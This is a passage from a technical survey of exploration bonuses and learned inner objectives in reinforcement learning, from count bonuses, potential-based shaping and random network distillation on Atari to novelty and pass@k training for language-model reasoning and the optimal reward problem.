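Here n also includes imaginary observations that represent the prior. After 100 observations, this bonus is about a tenth the size of β/√n. The error in an estimated average is typically about 1/√n, so a 1/√n bonus covers how wrong the current estimate may be. But one more observation changes the estimated transition probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, so a 1/n bonus is enough to cover what the agent could gain by updating its beliefs.

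Kolter and Ng prove that with β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, the agent is within ε of Bayes-optimal on all but about |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This number grows more slowly with the number of states than Strehl and Littman's, but Kolter and Ng compare the agent with the best learner for the prior, while Strehl and Littman compare it with the best policy for the actual environment.

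Kolter and Ng also prove that any bonus that falls faster than 1/√n can leave an agent stuck on a worse action forever. Suppose one machine pays 1 with probability 0.75, another always pays a known 0.7, and the bonus on the uncertain machine is 1/n. If the uncertain machine pays at most once in its first three plays (a 16% chance), its average payout plus bonus falls to 0.67 or less by the third play, and the agent switches to the known machine for good. With a bonus of 1/√n, one win in three plays would give a total of 0.91, and the agent would keep playing the uncertain machine.

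Here the mistake reduces reward by only 0.05 per step, and a Bayes-optimal learner may also accept such a risk. In a small test with five states in a chain, Kolter and Ng's agent earned more reward than one with a 1/√n bonus because it spent less time exploring. Both agents used β = 2.5, the best of many values tried. The theorem requires β = 72 for Kolter and Ng's agent, so its constants are a poor guide in practice. A strong but wrong prior hurt performance because it gave the agent a bad model and made it explore less.

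The best rate also depends on the outer objective. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, study agents that explore first, with no penalty for acting badly during that phase. They prove better bounds for 1/n bonuses than earlier work had given, which they call surprising. When regret during learning does count, theorists still use both 1/√n and 1/n terms. For example, the bonus in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) combines a 1/n term with 1/√n terms scaled by how much the value of the next state varies.

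A bonus based only on counts treats all unfamiliar actions alike, even if the agent has good reason to expect some to be useless or dangerous. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012), by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, bases the bonus on a Bayesian prior instead. This method compared well with other approximate Bayesian methods in Hunt the Wumpus, a game in which too much exploration can kill the agent.

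### Exploring by random draws

An agent can also explore without a bonus by *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling. It draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts as if it were the true one, and updates its beliefs with the results. It therefore tries each action with roughly the probability it assigns to that action being the best.

In the ten-step example, the agent tries the new machine with probability 0.3 at each step until it knows the answer. The table compares its expected total with those of other agents. The agents with a bonus add β/(1 + n) to the new machine's expected payment, where n is the number of times they have played it.

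| Agent | Expected total over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.00 |
| Bonus with β = 0.5 | 6.15 |
| Bonus with β = 2.8 | 4.75 |
| Posterior sampling | 5.82 |
| Bayes-optimal | 6.15 |
| Knows the machine in advance | 6.50 |

The small bonus gives the best possible result for a learner. With the large bonus, the agent plays a worthless machine five times before giving up, and does worse than the greedy agent. Posterior sampling needs no β, but it often delays the trial and doesn't account for how many steps remain.

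In larger problems, the agent has to follow a consistent plan for long enough to learn something. Many algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action, which rarely produces such a plan. If a reward lies behind 20 choices in a row between two doors, random choices reach it about once in a million attempts. In *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) have the agent draw a random but plausible estimate of every action's value and act on it. They prove a near-optimal regret bound for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and report large gains in efficiency over random actions. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which applies count bonuses to language models, notes that posterior sampling has guarantees similar to those of bonuses when states can be listed in a table or values are linear in known features.

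### Value of information and value of opportunity

Bonuses can also reward things other than information. Lidayan and colleagues split the Bayes-optimal value V* of a state (s, h) into two parts:

Value of opportunity: V*(s, h₀)

Value of information: V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

Here h₀ is the initial history, before the agent has learned anything. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation is worth under the agent's initial beliefs, and the value of information is how much the agent's later observations have added to that.

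With nine steps left in the slot-machine example, an agent that has not tried the new machine can expect a total of 5.5. Seeing the machine pay raises this to 9, so that information is worth 3.5. Seeing it fail lowers it to 4.5, so that information is worth −1. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average is 0.35. The bonus was larger, at 1.35, because it was calculated for an agent that would otherwise never try the machine, whereas this agent can still try it.

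The split between the value of information and the value of opportunity helps explain what different bonuses do. Rewards for novelty or prediction errors are meant to signal the value of information. A reward for getting closer to a visible goal signals the value of opportunity, because the agent learns nothing new by approaching it. Some penalties also correct the value of opportunity. For example, a penalty for surprises can keep a driverless car away from erratic traffic before it has had an accident, though in a safe environment the same penalty can make an agent stare at a blank wall.

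An agent's expected regret is the sum of what its individual choices lose:

regret = E[ Σ over t of γᵗ · (V*(s, h) − Q*(s, h, a)) ]

where (s, h) is the state at step t, a is the action the agent takes there, and Q* is the Bayes-optimal value of that action. A bonus reduces regret only if it leads the agent to better actions. It need not equal the value of information, as the β of 0.5 in the table shows, but it must rank the actions well.

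### The noisy television

A bonus for prediction errors can fail badly when part of the environment is random. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it earns a large bonus at every press and may stop exploring the maze, even though it has nothing useful to learn from the television. Burda and colleagues described this *noisy-television problem* in 2018.

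Lidayan and colleagues reproduced the problem in an environment with eight states. Two states near the start act as the television, and pressing the button moves the agent to one of them at random. The only real reward is 1, at the far end. The agent also receives a bonus of η/2 times the distance between the predicted and actual next state. At the television, the prediction is wrong half the time, so the bonus averages η/4 per step. When η = 4, this average equals the real reward, and the agent can start collecting the bonus almost immediately. When η was 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch television and earned almost no real reward.

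Other measures of novelty avoid this trap but have their own weaknesses. A count bonus shrinks as the agent sees the same pictures again, but it would stay high if the television had endless new channels. An agent can also earn a reward for *information gain*, the reduction in its uncertainty about how the environment works. This reward stops once the agent knows that the pictures are random, but it doesn't depend on how useful the information is. In the slot-machine example, the first trial provides 0.88 bits even at the last step, when the agent can no longer use the information.

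### Bonuses that preserve optimal behaviour

Some bonuses can guide an agent without changing which behaviour is best. In 1999, Ng and colleagues introduced *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), its potential, and adds a bonus for moving from s to s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

An agent that moves to a state with a higher potential gains a bonus, but it loses it again when it moves back. Over a whole run, every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

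Σ over t of γᵗ · [γφ(s(t+1)) − φ(s(t))] = −φ(s(0))

if φ is bounded and the run never ends. The total does not depend on what the agent does, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. A learner that has not yet found that policy can still benefit, because it gets feedback before it reaches a real reward.

A potential that depends only on the physical state can't reward an agent for what it has learned. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential φ depend on the whole history h. They prove that an optimal learner for the modified rewards is also Bayes-optimal for the original ones. They also prove the converse, that for any bonus without this form, there is some problem in which the bonus misleads even an optimal learner.

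This theorem is about choosing the best learning algorithm. Most agents instead search for a fixed policy within one environment, and for them Lidayan and colleagues add two conditions: φ must be bounded, and it must never decrease during training. Within an episode of N steps, the bonuses add up to

γᴺφ(end) − φ(start)

A policy can influence only the final potential. Since φ is bounded and never falls, for any ε > 0 its remaining increases eventually become too small to offset a loss of more than ε in real reward. From then on, the best policy for the modified rewards is within ε of the best for the real ones. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, so when one ends early the designer must add the bonuses from the missing steps. The proof also doesn't bound how long the guarantee takes to apply, so training could end first.

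### Experiments with potentials

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the conditions with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and the discount factor is 0.9. After the agent has tried k levers, the bonus is 0.9(k + 1) − k for a new lever and 0.9k − k for an old one, so a new lever always earns 0.9 more. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull earns the same bonus and the choice depends only on the real reward. In the experiment, agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without it and still settled on the right one.

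A bonus for variety in the last ten pulls did not have this property, and agents with it kept leaving the right lever. Pulling another lever once loses them 10 points, but it raises the bonus by about 3.3 on each of ten steps (using natural logarithms).

The team also tested Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley loses 1 point per step until it reaches a flag on a hill. It first has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The researchers tried three bonuses based on the car's distance from the lowest point of the valley:

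| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance, as a direct reward | The car avoided the flag to collect more bonus |
| Current distance, as a potential | The best policy stayed the same, but learning did not improve |
| Greatest distance so far (smoothed), as a potential | The car learned to reach the flag sooner |

The direct reward was four times the car's distance from the lowest point, so any step spent more than 0.25 units away earned more than the 1-point penalty for taking it. With the current distance as the potential, the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back, even though it had to roll back to gain speed. The greatest distance reached so far cannot fall, so using it as the potential rewards progress without penalising the car for turning round.

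A learner can also explore more than the information is worth. In another experiment, an outer algorithm trained agents on many pairs of slot machines, with ten plays per pair. One machine in each pair paid out with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. At first the agents switched machines too often. To encourage them to stay with the first machine that paid out, the researchers used the number of times an agent had played it as a potential. Training became faster and still reached the best strategy. When the researchers gave this number directly as a reward, the agents stayed with the first machine that paid out even when it was the worse one.

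To fix the noisy-television bonus, Lidayan and colleagues split it into two potentials. One gives each state a fixed novelty score, so staying at the television adds no reward. The other is the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, which watching random pictures cannot keep improving. Agents with this bonus found the real reward sooner than agents without one and did not get stuck at the television.

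### Does preserving the optimum make a bonus less useful?

These test problems are small, and a guarantee about the best policy does not ensure that an agent learns quickly. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier ways of converting bonuses into a form that preserves the best policy. In a game with long episodes and very rare rewards, none of the converted bonuses did better than the unconverted one.

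One of these methods gives the agent the bonus during an episode and subtracts all of it at the last step. Lidayan and colleagues object to this subtraction when the bonus represents information, because what an agent learns in one episode remains useful in the next. Their potentials carry over between episodes, but Forbes and colleagues did not include them in the comparison.

Forbes and colleagues propose correcting the bonus only when it would change which actions are best. Their method estimates the real reward and the bonus that will follow each action. If the bonus would make a worse action look better, or a best action look worse, the method adjusts it just enough to prevent this. Otherwise the bonus is unchanged, so the total bonus can depend on what the agent does.

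This does not contradict the theorem that only potential-based bonuses are safe. The theorem covers bonuses that the designer fixes in advance and that must work in every problem, while the new method adapts its bonus to each problem. The method's guarantee requires the true values of the actions, which the agent has to estimate from its own experience. These estimates are least reliable for the actions it has rarely tried, which is where it most needs a bonus.

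## How well do exploration bonuses work in practice?

Most guarantees for exploration bonuses cover problems with few states. For larger problems, the standard test has been Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, avoid a moving creature, fetch a key and carry it back to a door. The first level has 24 rooms. An agent that presses buttons at random finds the key about once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room about once in a few million. Most early agents scored close to zero.

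Counting visits does not work here, because each state is a screen image and the same image rarely appears twice. Almost every count would be zero, so almost every screen would earn the same bonus. A useful measure of novelty has to account for how similar a new screen is to earlier ones.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive counts from a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on that screen once more. If the model simply counted N visits in n steps, these would be

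ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving the two equations for N gives the *pseudo-count*:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A familiar screen barely changes the model, so its pseudo-count is high. For example, if ρ is 0.001 and one more look raises it to 0.0011, N is about 10. If one more look doubles it to 0.002, N is about 1. The agent's bonus was

0.05 / √(N + 0.01)

which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 when N is 1 and 0.016 when N is 10.

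The researchers added this bonus to a version of DQN, a standard agent that learns the value of each action. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had visited 15 rooms, compared with two without the bonus, and averaged 2,461 points. Its average rose to 3,439 after 100 million frames.

The gain depended heavily on the rest of the learner. With A3C, the algorithm that UNREAL extends, the bonus raised the average score only from 0.06 to 142.5 after 200 million frames. In those runs, losing a life ended the episode. When Bellemare and colleagues removed that rule, the A3C agent with the bonus averaged 1,127.

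### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure novelty with two neural networks. The target network f has random parameters that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent visits. The bonus is the predictor's error:

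‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is small on screens that resemble earlier ones and larger on unfamiliar ones. The target's output depends only on the current screen, so random events in the game do not make it unpredictable. This avoids one cause of the noisy-television problem. A comparison agent instead received a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated an action at random and the agent could not predict which room it would be in.

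The researchers estimated future bonuses and future game rewards separately, which let them use a different discount factor for each. Raising the discount factor for game rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the one for bonuses as well lowered it.

The table shows average scores after about two billion frames for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the bonus:

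| Game | Game reward only | With bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in three of the six games. But PPO without a bonus scored about as high on Montezuma's Revenge as the pseudo-count agent had after 50 million frames. Scores from different papers therefore can't show how much a bonus contributes, because the algorithm and the amount of training also differ.

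The novelty bonus also did not lead the agent to plan far ahead. The first level has six doors and four keys, and each key works once. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, although opening the easier doors earns points immediately. Burda and colleagues report that their agent rarely saved the two keys.

### Results across 60 Atari games

The 2016 results already suggested that bonuses could do harm elsewhere. Bellemare and colleagues compared DQN, plain A3C and A3C with a pseudo-count bonus on 60 games. Plain A3C had the best score on 26 games and A3C with the bonus on 24. The bonus raised A3C's score on Zaxxon from 121 to 7,956 but lowered it on Up and Down from 34,363 to 8,706.

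Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, ran a more controlled comparison. They added each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. The baseline was Rainbow with simple random exploration, which takes a random action 1% of the time after an early period with more. The table shows a selection of average scores after 200 million frames:

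| Game | Random exploration | Pseudo-counts | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 12,133 | 2,675 |
| Yars' Revenge | 44,143 | 43,173 | 56,794 |

Of the 60 games, random network distillation had a higher average score than random exploration on 25 and a lower score on 34, though many of the differences were small. Both bonuses did much better than random exploration on Montezuma's Revenge, but neither gave a consistent advantage on the other games with rare rewards.

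Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five ordinary games, because researchers had usually tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge, which might explain why they did poorly elsewhere. Retuning did not change the overall result. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except with random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge. The most consistent improvement came from adding adjustable noise to the network's parameters, a method that uses no bonus.

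A better learning algorithm may have less need for an exploration bonus. On Venture, PPO without a bonus scored zero, while Rainbow with random exploration scored 1,592. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's memory is one reason. Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most informative parts more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without reaching it many times.

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces a simpler way to estimate the counts used in count-based bonuses and reports strong results on Montezuma's Revenge and eight control tasks. It acknowledges that count-based exploration is not the dominant approach in practice.

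### Why a fixed bonus distracts the agent

An agent with a bonus usually maximises the sum

task reward + λ · bonus

with the same λ throughout training. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, show how this can fail even when the task reward is easy to find. Their agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at a goal at the top of a small map. A corridor at the bottom contains dots that move to new random places in every episode, so the corridor keeps producing unfamiliar views.

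If the corridor gives an average bonus of 2 per step, any bonus weight λ above 0.5 makes staying there worth more than staying at the goal. A smaller λ avoids this but may be too weak to lead an agent to a distant reward in another game. In the experiment, an agent with random network distillation did worse than one trained on the task reward alone.

Even a bonus that fades can slow learning, because while it lasts the agent spends part of its training on unfamiliar places instead of improving a strategy that already works. In a game with frequent rewards, the agent would find those rewards through random actions anyway, so the bonus helps little.

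### Adjusting the bonus during training

Chen and colleagues propose a method called EIPO that sets the weight of the bonus by its effect on task reward. The aim is to maximise the combined reward under the constraint that the agent earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Nobody knows that best policy in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward as a stand-in. The main policy trains on

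(1 + α) · task reward + bonus

and the method updates α by

α ← α − β · (J_main − J_task)

where J_main and J_task are the task rewards that the two policies earn and β is a step size. If the main policy earns more task reward than the task-only policy, exploration is paying off, so α falls and the bonus counts for more. If it earns less, α rises. At α = 9, for example, a point of task reward counts ten times as much as a point of bonus. The policies also learn from each other's experience, so the task-only policy can use rewards that the main policy discovers.

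The researchers tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with at least five runs per game. They measured the probability that a run with one method scores higher than a run with another, averaged over the games:

| Comparison | Probability of a higher score |
|---|---|
| Fixed bonus against task reward only | 0.49 |
| EIPO against task reward only | 0.65 |
| EIPO against a bonus that fades on a fixed schedule | 0.59 |

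The fixed bonus was random network distillation with the single λ that worked best across games. On a smaller set of games, the team also tried several values of λ for each game, but none gave consistent improvements. This suggests that the best weight changes during training. In most games α rose over time, but in some it fell, which means more exploration was useful late in training.

EIPO's advantage came mainly from avoiding harm in games where the bonus was unhelpful. In games where random network distillation beat task reward alone, EIPO's average was slightly higher than the best fixed bonus's, but the difference was well within the uncertainty. EIPO also rescales the game's rewards, and this change alone slightly improved results with the ordinary bonus. In preliminary tests with a different bonus, the gains were less consistent, so EIPO may still need some tuning.

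### Why language models lose variety

Exploration has become a practical problem in training language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and training makes the correct answers more likely. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) states the usual objective as the expected reward of a single answer. Researchers call the corresponding score *pass@1*. They also report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

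pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has an 81% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 independent attempts, so it can have a high pass@16 even though most of its answers are wrong.

If two methods both solve a problem, the reward does not encourage the model to keep using both. Whichever method the model happens to use more often gets reinforced more, so the model uses it even more often. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simplified bandit problem, that two standard algorithms lose variety unless a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Even with the penalty, the final model cannot be more varied than the starting model.

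Researchers often measure variety by entropy:

H = −Σ π(a) · log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of choosing token a. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with lower entropy gave less varied answers and that a severe loss of entropy went with poorly calibrated confidence. *UloRL* (2025) traces much of the loss to correct answers in which the model already gave a token a very high probability. When the researchers stopped training on those tokens, entropy no longer fell in any of the three models they tested.

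This loss of variety mainly affects success over many attempts. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@k for small k but could leave it below the original model's for large k. Adding a novelty bonus based on the model's internal features kept pass@k competitive with both the original model and ordinary training at every k. This result does not show a clear gain in single-attempt accuracy.

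### Entropy bonuses

An obvious remedy is to add an entropy bonus, α · H, to the objective, which rewards the model for keeping its choices random. The weight α is hard to set. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) describes tests by Cui and colleagues in which a small α stabilised entropy but did not beat the baseline, while a large α made entropy explode. In the paper's own pilot runs with an entropy term, training broke down after about 70 steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that a fixed entropy weight is not enough to prevent collapse.

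Long answers may be part of the problem, because an entropy bonus encourages randomness at every token, including those where only one choice is correct. If each token in a 1,000-token solution has a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the solution, only about 37% of solutions avoid such an error. A useful bonus has to encourage different methods without making random mistakes more likely.

A higher sampling temperature during training makes unlikely tokens more common, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that this only delays the loss of entropy. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) still describes entropy collapse as a possible central obstacle to scaling up this kind of training.

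### Novelty bonuses for language models

Novelty bonuses compare whole answers instead of rewarding randomness at each token. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists versions based on visit counts, random network distillation and differences in meaning. These bonuses can also reward nonsense if it is unusual enough. *CDE* (2025) limits this risk by capping the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward. Other methods give the bonus only to correct answers.

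*ExTra* (2026) does the latter and reports a gain on both measures. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and compared it with ordinary GRPO training on correctness. ExTra combines the novelty bonus with a second technique, which restarts new attempts from promising partial answers. The table shows average scores in per cent over six benchmarks:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
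|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| Restarts only | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| Both | 52.0 | 73.2 |

The novelty bonus accounts for most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. The pass@16 average depends partly on very small tests. One of the largest gains, 20 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, amounts to solving six more of its 30 problems.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found no such benefit for an agent that answers questions by retrieving documents. The baseline agent earned a reward only for the exact correct answer. A second version earned an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved, whether or not its answer was correct. With 64 attempts per question, the version with the bonus solved four questions that the original model could not, but failed three that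 the original model could solve. Training without the bonus gave a larger net gain. The researchers suggest that the original model's searches were already so varied that the bonus had little to add. The comparison does not cover single-attempt accuracy.

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) found that a novelty bonus can also damage abilities that the reward does not measure. They computed the bonus by applying random network distillation to the internal features of language models, and added it to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The answers became more varied, but accuracy on mathematics fell slightly and performance on general-knowledge tests declined. A reward for correct mathematics cannot detect or repair damage outside mathematics, because it covers only a small part of what the model knows.

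ExTra also rewards novelty, but its results look different, possibly because of the baseline. DAPO already lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, so a bonus may have less to add, as it did with Rainbow. The two studies also used different measures of novelty.

Punjwani and Goldblum address this by training two models. An explorer trains with the novelty bonus, which it receives only for correct answers. A student is then trained to imitate up to 500 of the explorer's solutions, and continues with ordinary training on correctness. The student never receives the bonus, so it can learn from these solutions without taking on the explorer's changed parameters. Each student can then be the starting point for another explorer.

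The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, all tested on mathematics benchmarks. With 300 reinforcement learning steps in total, the students had higher pass@1 and pass@64 than models trained with DAPO for the same number of steps. They also beat DAPO runs four times as long.

Exploration may not explain the whole gain. For each problem, the researchers kept only the shortest correct solution that finished within a length limit and did not repeat itself, and they report that filtering for quality strongly improved the results. But performance peaked when the weight on novelty was about 0.5, which suggests the bonus contributed too.

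### Training for success in k attempts

Instead of adding a bonus, a designer can train directly on pass@k. A varied set of answers then becomes valuable, because one success is enough. By the chain rule, the gradient for a question with success probability p is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

For a single question, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction and differ only in weight. With k = 8, the weight is 3.8 for a question with p = 0.1, 0.06 for p = 0.5 and less than one millionth for p = 0.9. Training on pass@k therefore concentrates on hard questions and almost ignores easy ones.

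The same thing happens when training estimates pass@k from a group of answers. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the estimate for N answers, of which N_wrong are wrong:

1 − C(N_wrong, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N. With 16 answers and k = 8, a question with nine or more correct answers already has the highest possible score, because every choice of eight includes a correct one. The model then learns nothing further from that question, even if almost half of its answers are wrong.

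Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues explain in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) how this can lower single-attempt accuracy. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so a change that helps with hard questions can make it worse at easy ones. For example, suppose training lowers the success probability on an easy question from 0.90 to 0.75 and raises it on a hard one from 0.05 to 0.12. Average pass@8 rises from 67% to 82%, but average pass@1 falls from 47.5% to 43.5%.

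They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 with 2,000 mathematics problems. The table shows results on 500 held-out problems, averaged over five runs. The last column is the cosine between the gradients of pass@1 and pass@8:

| Training step | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
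| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

Single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points from its level before this training, while success in eight attempts rose by about 1.7. The training therefore made single-attempt accuracy worse, rather than just improving it less than pass@1 training would have. The negative cosine is more informative here than in the earlier work on auxiliary tasks, because the researchers measured the gradients on held-out problems.

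They found the same conflict in the gradients of two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But they used only very easy and very hard problems for that test, which probably made the conflict look stronger than it would on a typical set of problems.

The conflict does not always occur. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training on pass@k improved success over many attempts without lowering pass@1. This result is compatible with Barakat and colleagues' theory, in which pass@1 falls only if the hard questions shift the shared parameters in a harmful direction and are weighted heavily enough. A larger k can make such a drop more likely.

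A designer who cares about single-attempt performance can also give hard questions more weight while still training on easy ones. MaxRL, from the first section, does this. Its weight on a question never falls below 1, so the model keeps learning from questions it usually gets right.

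## Can a good inner objective be found by search instead of by design?

People designed most of the penalties, auxiliary tasks and bonuses described so far, and left only their weights to be tuned. An algorithm can also search for the inner objective itself. It trains learners on different candidate objectives and keeps the candidates that lead to a high outer score.

### The optimal reward problem

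Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state this search formally for agents that learn from reward. Let F(h) be the designer's score for an agent's whole history h, from its first step to its last. The optimal reward function is

r* = argmax over r of E[ F(h) ]

The expectation averages over the environments the agent might face and over the histories it might produce while learning from r. This expectation is V(L) from the first section, with a reward function as the inner objective. The score covers the agent's whole life, so a reward that leads to good behaviour only after a long delay scores lower.

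The idea of searching for an inner objective comes from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but animals pursue many things that have no direct link with reproduction. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys work on mechanical puzzles for hours without a reward. Singh and colleagues treat curiosity as a reward that evolution built in because it helped animals to reproduce. An older theory, that animals learn to value such activities because they have led to food in the past, doesn't explain why children explore very soon after birth, or why the urge to explore persists without food when learned associations fade.

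In this account, the reward that evolution builds in can reflect only what holds across many environments, such as the fact that opening things can lead to food. The animal has to learn where the food is in its own environment.

Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent in a grid of 36 squares, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contains food. The food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent must open a closed box and eat at the very next step. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The designer's score is the number of times the agent eats. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions that depended on hunger and on the state of the boxes. The table compares the best of them with the best reward that depended on eating alone:

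| Agent's situation | Best reward for eating alone | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box open | −0.005 | 0.2 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box, other box closed | −0.005 | 0.1 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.005 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.005 | −0.02 |

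The best reward function rewards the agent for opening boxes, which doesn't count toward the designer's score. With this reward function, the agent learned to run back and forth between the boxes. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed, which takes ten steps on average and is slower than walking to the other box. Some of the 54,000 reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents missed chances to eat.

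In another version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward again favoured opening them, so the agent already knew where the boxes were when food appeared.

The small negative reward for hunger also matters. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but it can change how an agent learns. This agent's value estimates start near zero. The estimates for actions it has tried without finding food soon fall below those for untried actions, so it switches to the untried ones.

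### How well searched rewards carry over

Search also found the rewards that helped the worm-eating bird of the first section, but they gave no gain once the bird could plan optimally. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from such rewards. This follows almost directly from how they define that agent, because its designer can choose any rule that maps histories to actions, and the best of these rules already maximises the designer's score.

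Two further experiments tested whether a reward found in one environment helps in another. In "Dark Room", the bird's location sensor cannot tell two neighbouring dark squares apart. With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering the dark squares and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. In "Windy", a fan blows the bird away from the worm, but in the bird's model the worm's position has no effect on the bird's movement. In both environments, a longer route avoids the problem.

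The researchers searched over mixtures of three rewards, for eating, for trying rare actions and for errors in the bird's model. The table gives worms per thousand steps:

| Reward | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best reward for Dark Room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best reward for Windy | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best behaviour that takes the long route | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other environment as in its own, but the two environments pose similar problems, so this is only a small test of transfer. The search gave model errors a large negative weight, which is the opposite of a curiosity bonus. A curiosity bonus is meant for an agent that can learn from its errors, but this bird's model could never represent the dark squares or the fan correctly, so the bird did best by avoiding them.

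Sorg and colleagues also used Acrobot, a standard task they had not built themselves, in which an agent swings a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The designer's reward is −1 per step. In their search, a reward of roughly the tip's height minus 0.1 worked better than the designer's reward at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest. At many resolutions, changing the reward helped more than choosing a better resolution.

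### The gradient through one training step

The boxes experiment searched over seven numbers. Ten possible values for each would give ten million reward functions, and a reward computed by a neural network has thousands of parameters. Larger searches are possible with a *meta-gradient*, which measures how a small change in the inner objective would change the outer score.

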